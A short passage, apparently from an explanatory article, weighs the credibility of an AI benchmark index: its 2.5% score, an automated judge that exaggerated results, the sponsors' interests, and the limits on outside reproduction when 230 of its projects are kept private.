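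But an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. The researchers behind the index also published the score of 2.5%, which made no AI company look good, and reported that their automated judge's results were exaggerated. They have interests of their own, since the Center for AI Safety campaigns about AI's dangers and Scale AI is part of the industry. The best protection is a result that outsiders can reproduce, which the index only partly allows. Keeping 230 projects private makes it hard for companies to train on them, but outsiders can inspect only the ten public projects and the judging software, and must trust the researchers about the rest.
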